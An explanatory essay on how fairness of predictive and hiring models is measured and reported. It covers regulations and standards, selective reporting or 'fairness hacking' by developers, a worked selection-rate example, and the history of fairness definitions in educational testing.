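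Other rules are less specific about the calculation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, but it doesn't specify a metric and leaves the technical detail to standards. The international report ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes several common metrics but requires none. The engineering standard IEEE 7003-2024 mainly sets out a process for identifying and documenting bias, so two companies could follow it carefully and still publish results that aren't comparable.

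In 2024, Gary Collins and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for medical papers on prediction models. Authors who follow it should describe known health inequalities between groups, explain anything they did to address fairness, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. The checklist does not specify a fairness metric. This is a sensible compromise, because readers can calculate many of the gaps between groups from each group's results. But authors still decide which subgroups are important and which performance measures to report.

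### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

Common definitions could also make it harder to pick a flattering metric. Putman and colleagues describe "fairness washing", in which someone calculates many metrics and reports only those on which the model does well. This would be easy to do with the hiring model, for which the table lists the results of three common tests applied to five base measures.

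| Base measure | Difference of at most 0.1 | Difference of at most 0.2 | Ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| True positive rate | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| False positive rate | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Accuracy | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Precision | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |

The model passes 10 of the 15 tests. An employer and a critic could both report its results truthfully, with the employer citing any of the ten passes and the critic any of the five failures.

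*One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes using multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, to expose such choices. Researchers list the reasonable options at each step of designing and evaluating a model, run every combination, and report the whole range of results. In a case study on predicting public health care coverage, evaluation choices alone led to very different fairness scores for the same model. The paper warns that someone could exploit these choices to "hack" a metric and make a discriminating model look fair.

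A fixed definition would rule out some of this. If a regulator required the ratio of selection rates, the employer would have to report 0.64. But the employer would still decide whom to count. Suppose 40 of the rejected applicants in group B, and none in group A, left part of the form blank. If the employer excludes these applications as incomplete, group B's selection rate rises from 32/100 to 32/60, or 0.53. The ratio is then 0.50/0.53 = 0.94, and the model passes without any change to its decisions.

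A multiverse analysis would reveal this choice if it were included, but the person running the analysis decides which choices to include. A simpler safeguard is for developers to state the metric, groups, exclusions and tolerance before they see any results. The field does not have to agree on a definition for this to work.

It remains unclear how common fairness hacking is. Putman and colleagues found that the typical paper reported three metrics, but a short list may reflect habit or lack of space. Detecting selective reporting would require comparing what researchers planned to measure with what they published.

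### What happened in educational testing

Researchers in educational testing had the same argument half a century ago, as Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell describe in a 2019 history of test fairness. Those whose early definitions of a fair test resemble today's metrics never agreed on a single definition, and by the late 1970s most had stopped looking for one.

One reason was that some of the definitions gave inconsistent results. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick showed in 1976 that a definition could reach one verdict when applied to the people selected and another when applied to the people rejected. Robert Thorndike's criterion, mentioned earlier, compares the number of people selected with the number who are qualified. Suppose each group has 100 applicants:

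| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected / qualified | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Rejected / unqualified | 60/50 = 1.20 | 84/80 = 1.05 |

The first row suggests that the employer treats the groups alike, but the second suggests that it rejects too many people from group A. The definition includes no reason for using selections rather than rejections.

Testing specialists then narrowed their focus to whether a particular exam question is harder for one group than for another group of similar ability. Their method, called differential item functioning, compares people from different groups who have the same total score. If 70% of people in group A with a total of 30 answer a question correctly, but only 50% of people in group B with the same total do, the test's makers review the question and may drop it. In the late 1980s the Educational Testing Service, a large US test maker,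 began sorting questions into three bands by the size of this gap.

Screening test questions for bias is the most encouraging precedent for a shared definition. Test makers agreed on a procedure and a tolerance, and screening became routine. But they agreed by setting aside the issue that had divided them. The method uses total scores to decide who has similar ability, so it can't detect bias that disadvantages group B to the same degree on every question. It also can't show whether a university should use the test to choose students.

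Employers in the United States got a common measure from the government rather than from researchers, who still had no agreed definition of fairness by 1978. That year, the agencies that wrote the Uniform Guidelines adopted a simple ratio of selection rates.

### Definitions, data, incentives and legal duty

Data are the most basic requirement, since an auditor can't use any definition without knowing which group people belong to. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* gives a lack of diverse data and uncertainty about best practice as the two main reasons why medical papers omit fairness metrics.

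The first reason does not explain every case. The review's example of limited diversity is a heart disease study with more than 9 million patient records, in which other ethnic groups made up less than 15% of patients. Even if they made up only 5%, that would be 450,000 people. Smaller ethnic groups among them might still be hard to study, but a broad comparison of error rates needs only a few hundred patients who develop the disease in each group. The study could have included such a comparison even though most of its patients were white.

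The interviews with developers suggest that whether anyone measures fairness depends more on incentives and formal requirements than on definitions. One participant said there had been no trade-off to make on a project because nobody had asked for fairness. A law, a client or a journal editor can impose such a requirement. New York's experience suggests that a legal duty achieves little if the people it covers can decide that it does not apply to them.

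Shared definitions matter more once people have to report fairness metrics. If one hospital reports the gap in true positive rates and another reports the ratio of selection rates, nobody can tell which hospital's model treats patients more equally. If a reporting requirement doesn't define the metric, people may also be tempted to choose one that their model passes. The four-fifths rule shows the opposite danger, that everyone reports the same number but few remember its purpose.

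This ranking is tentative because most of the evidence describes practice at one time, not before and after a change. All 45 papers in the scoping review appeared before the TRIPOD+AI checklist, so researchers could make that comparison by repeating the search on later papers. If many more of those reported results by group, it would suggest that a reporting requirement can change practice even when it leaves the choice of metric open.
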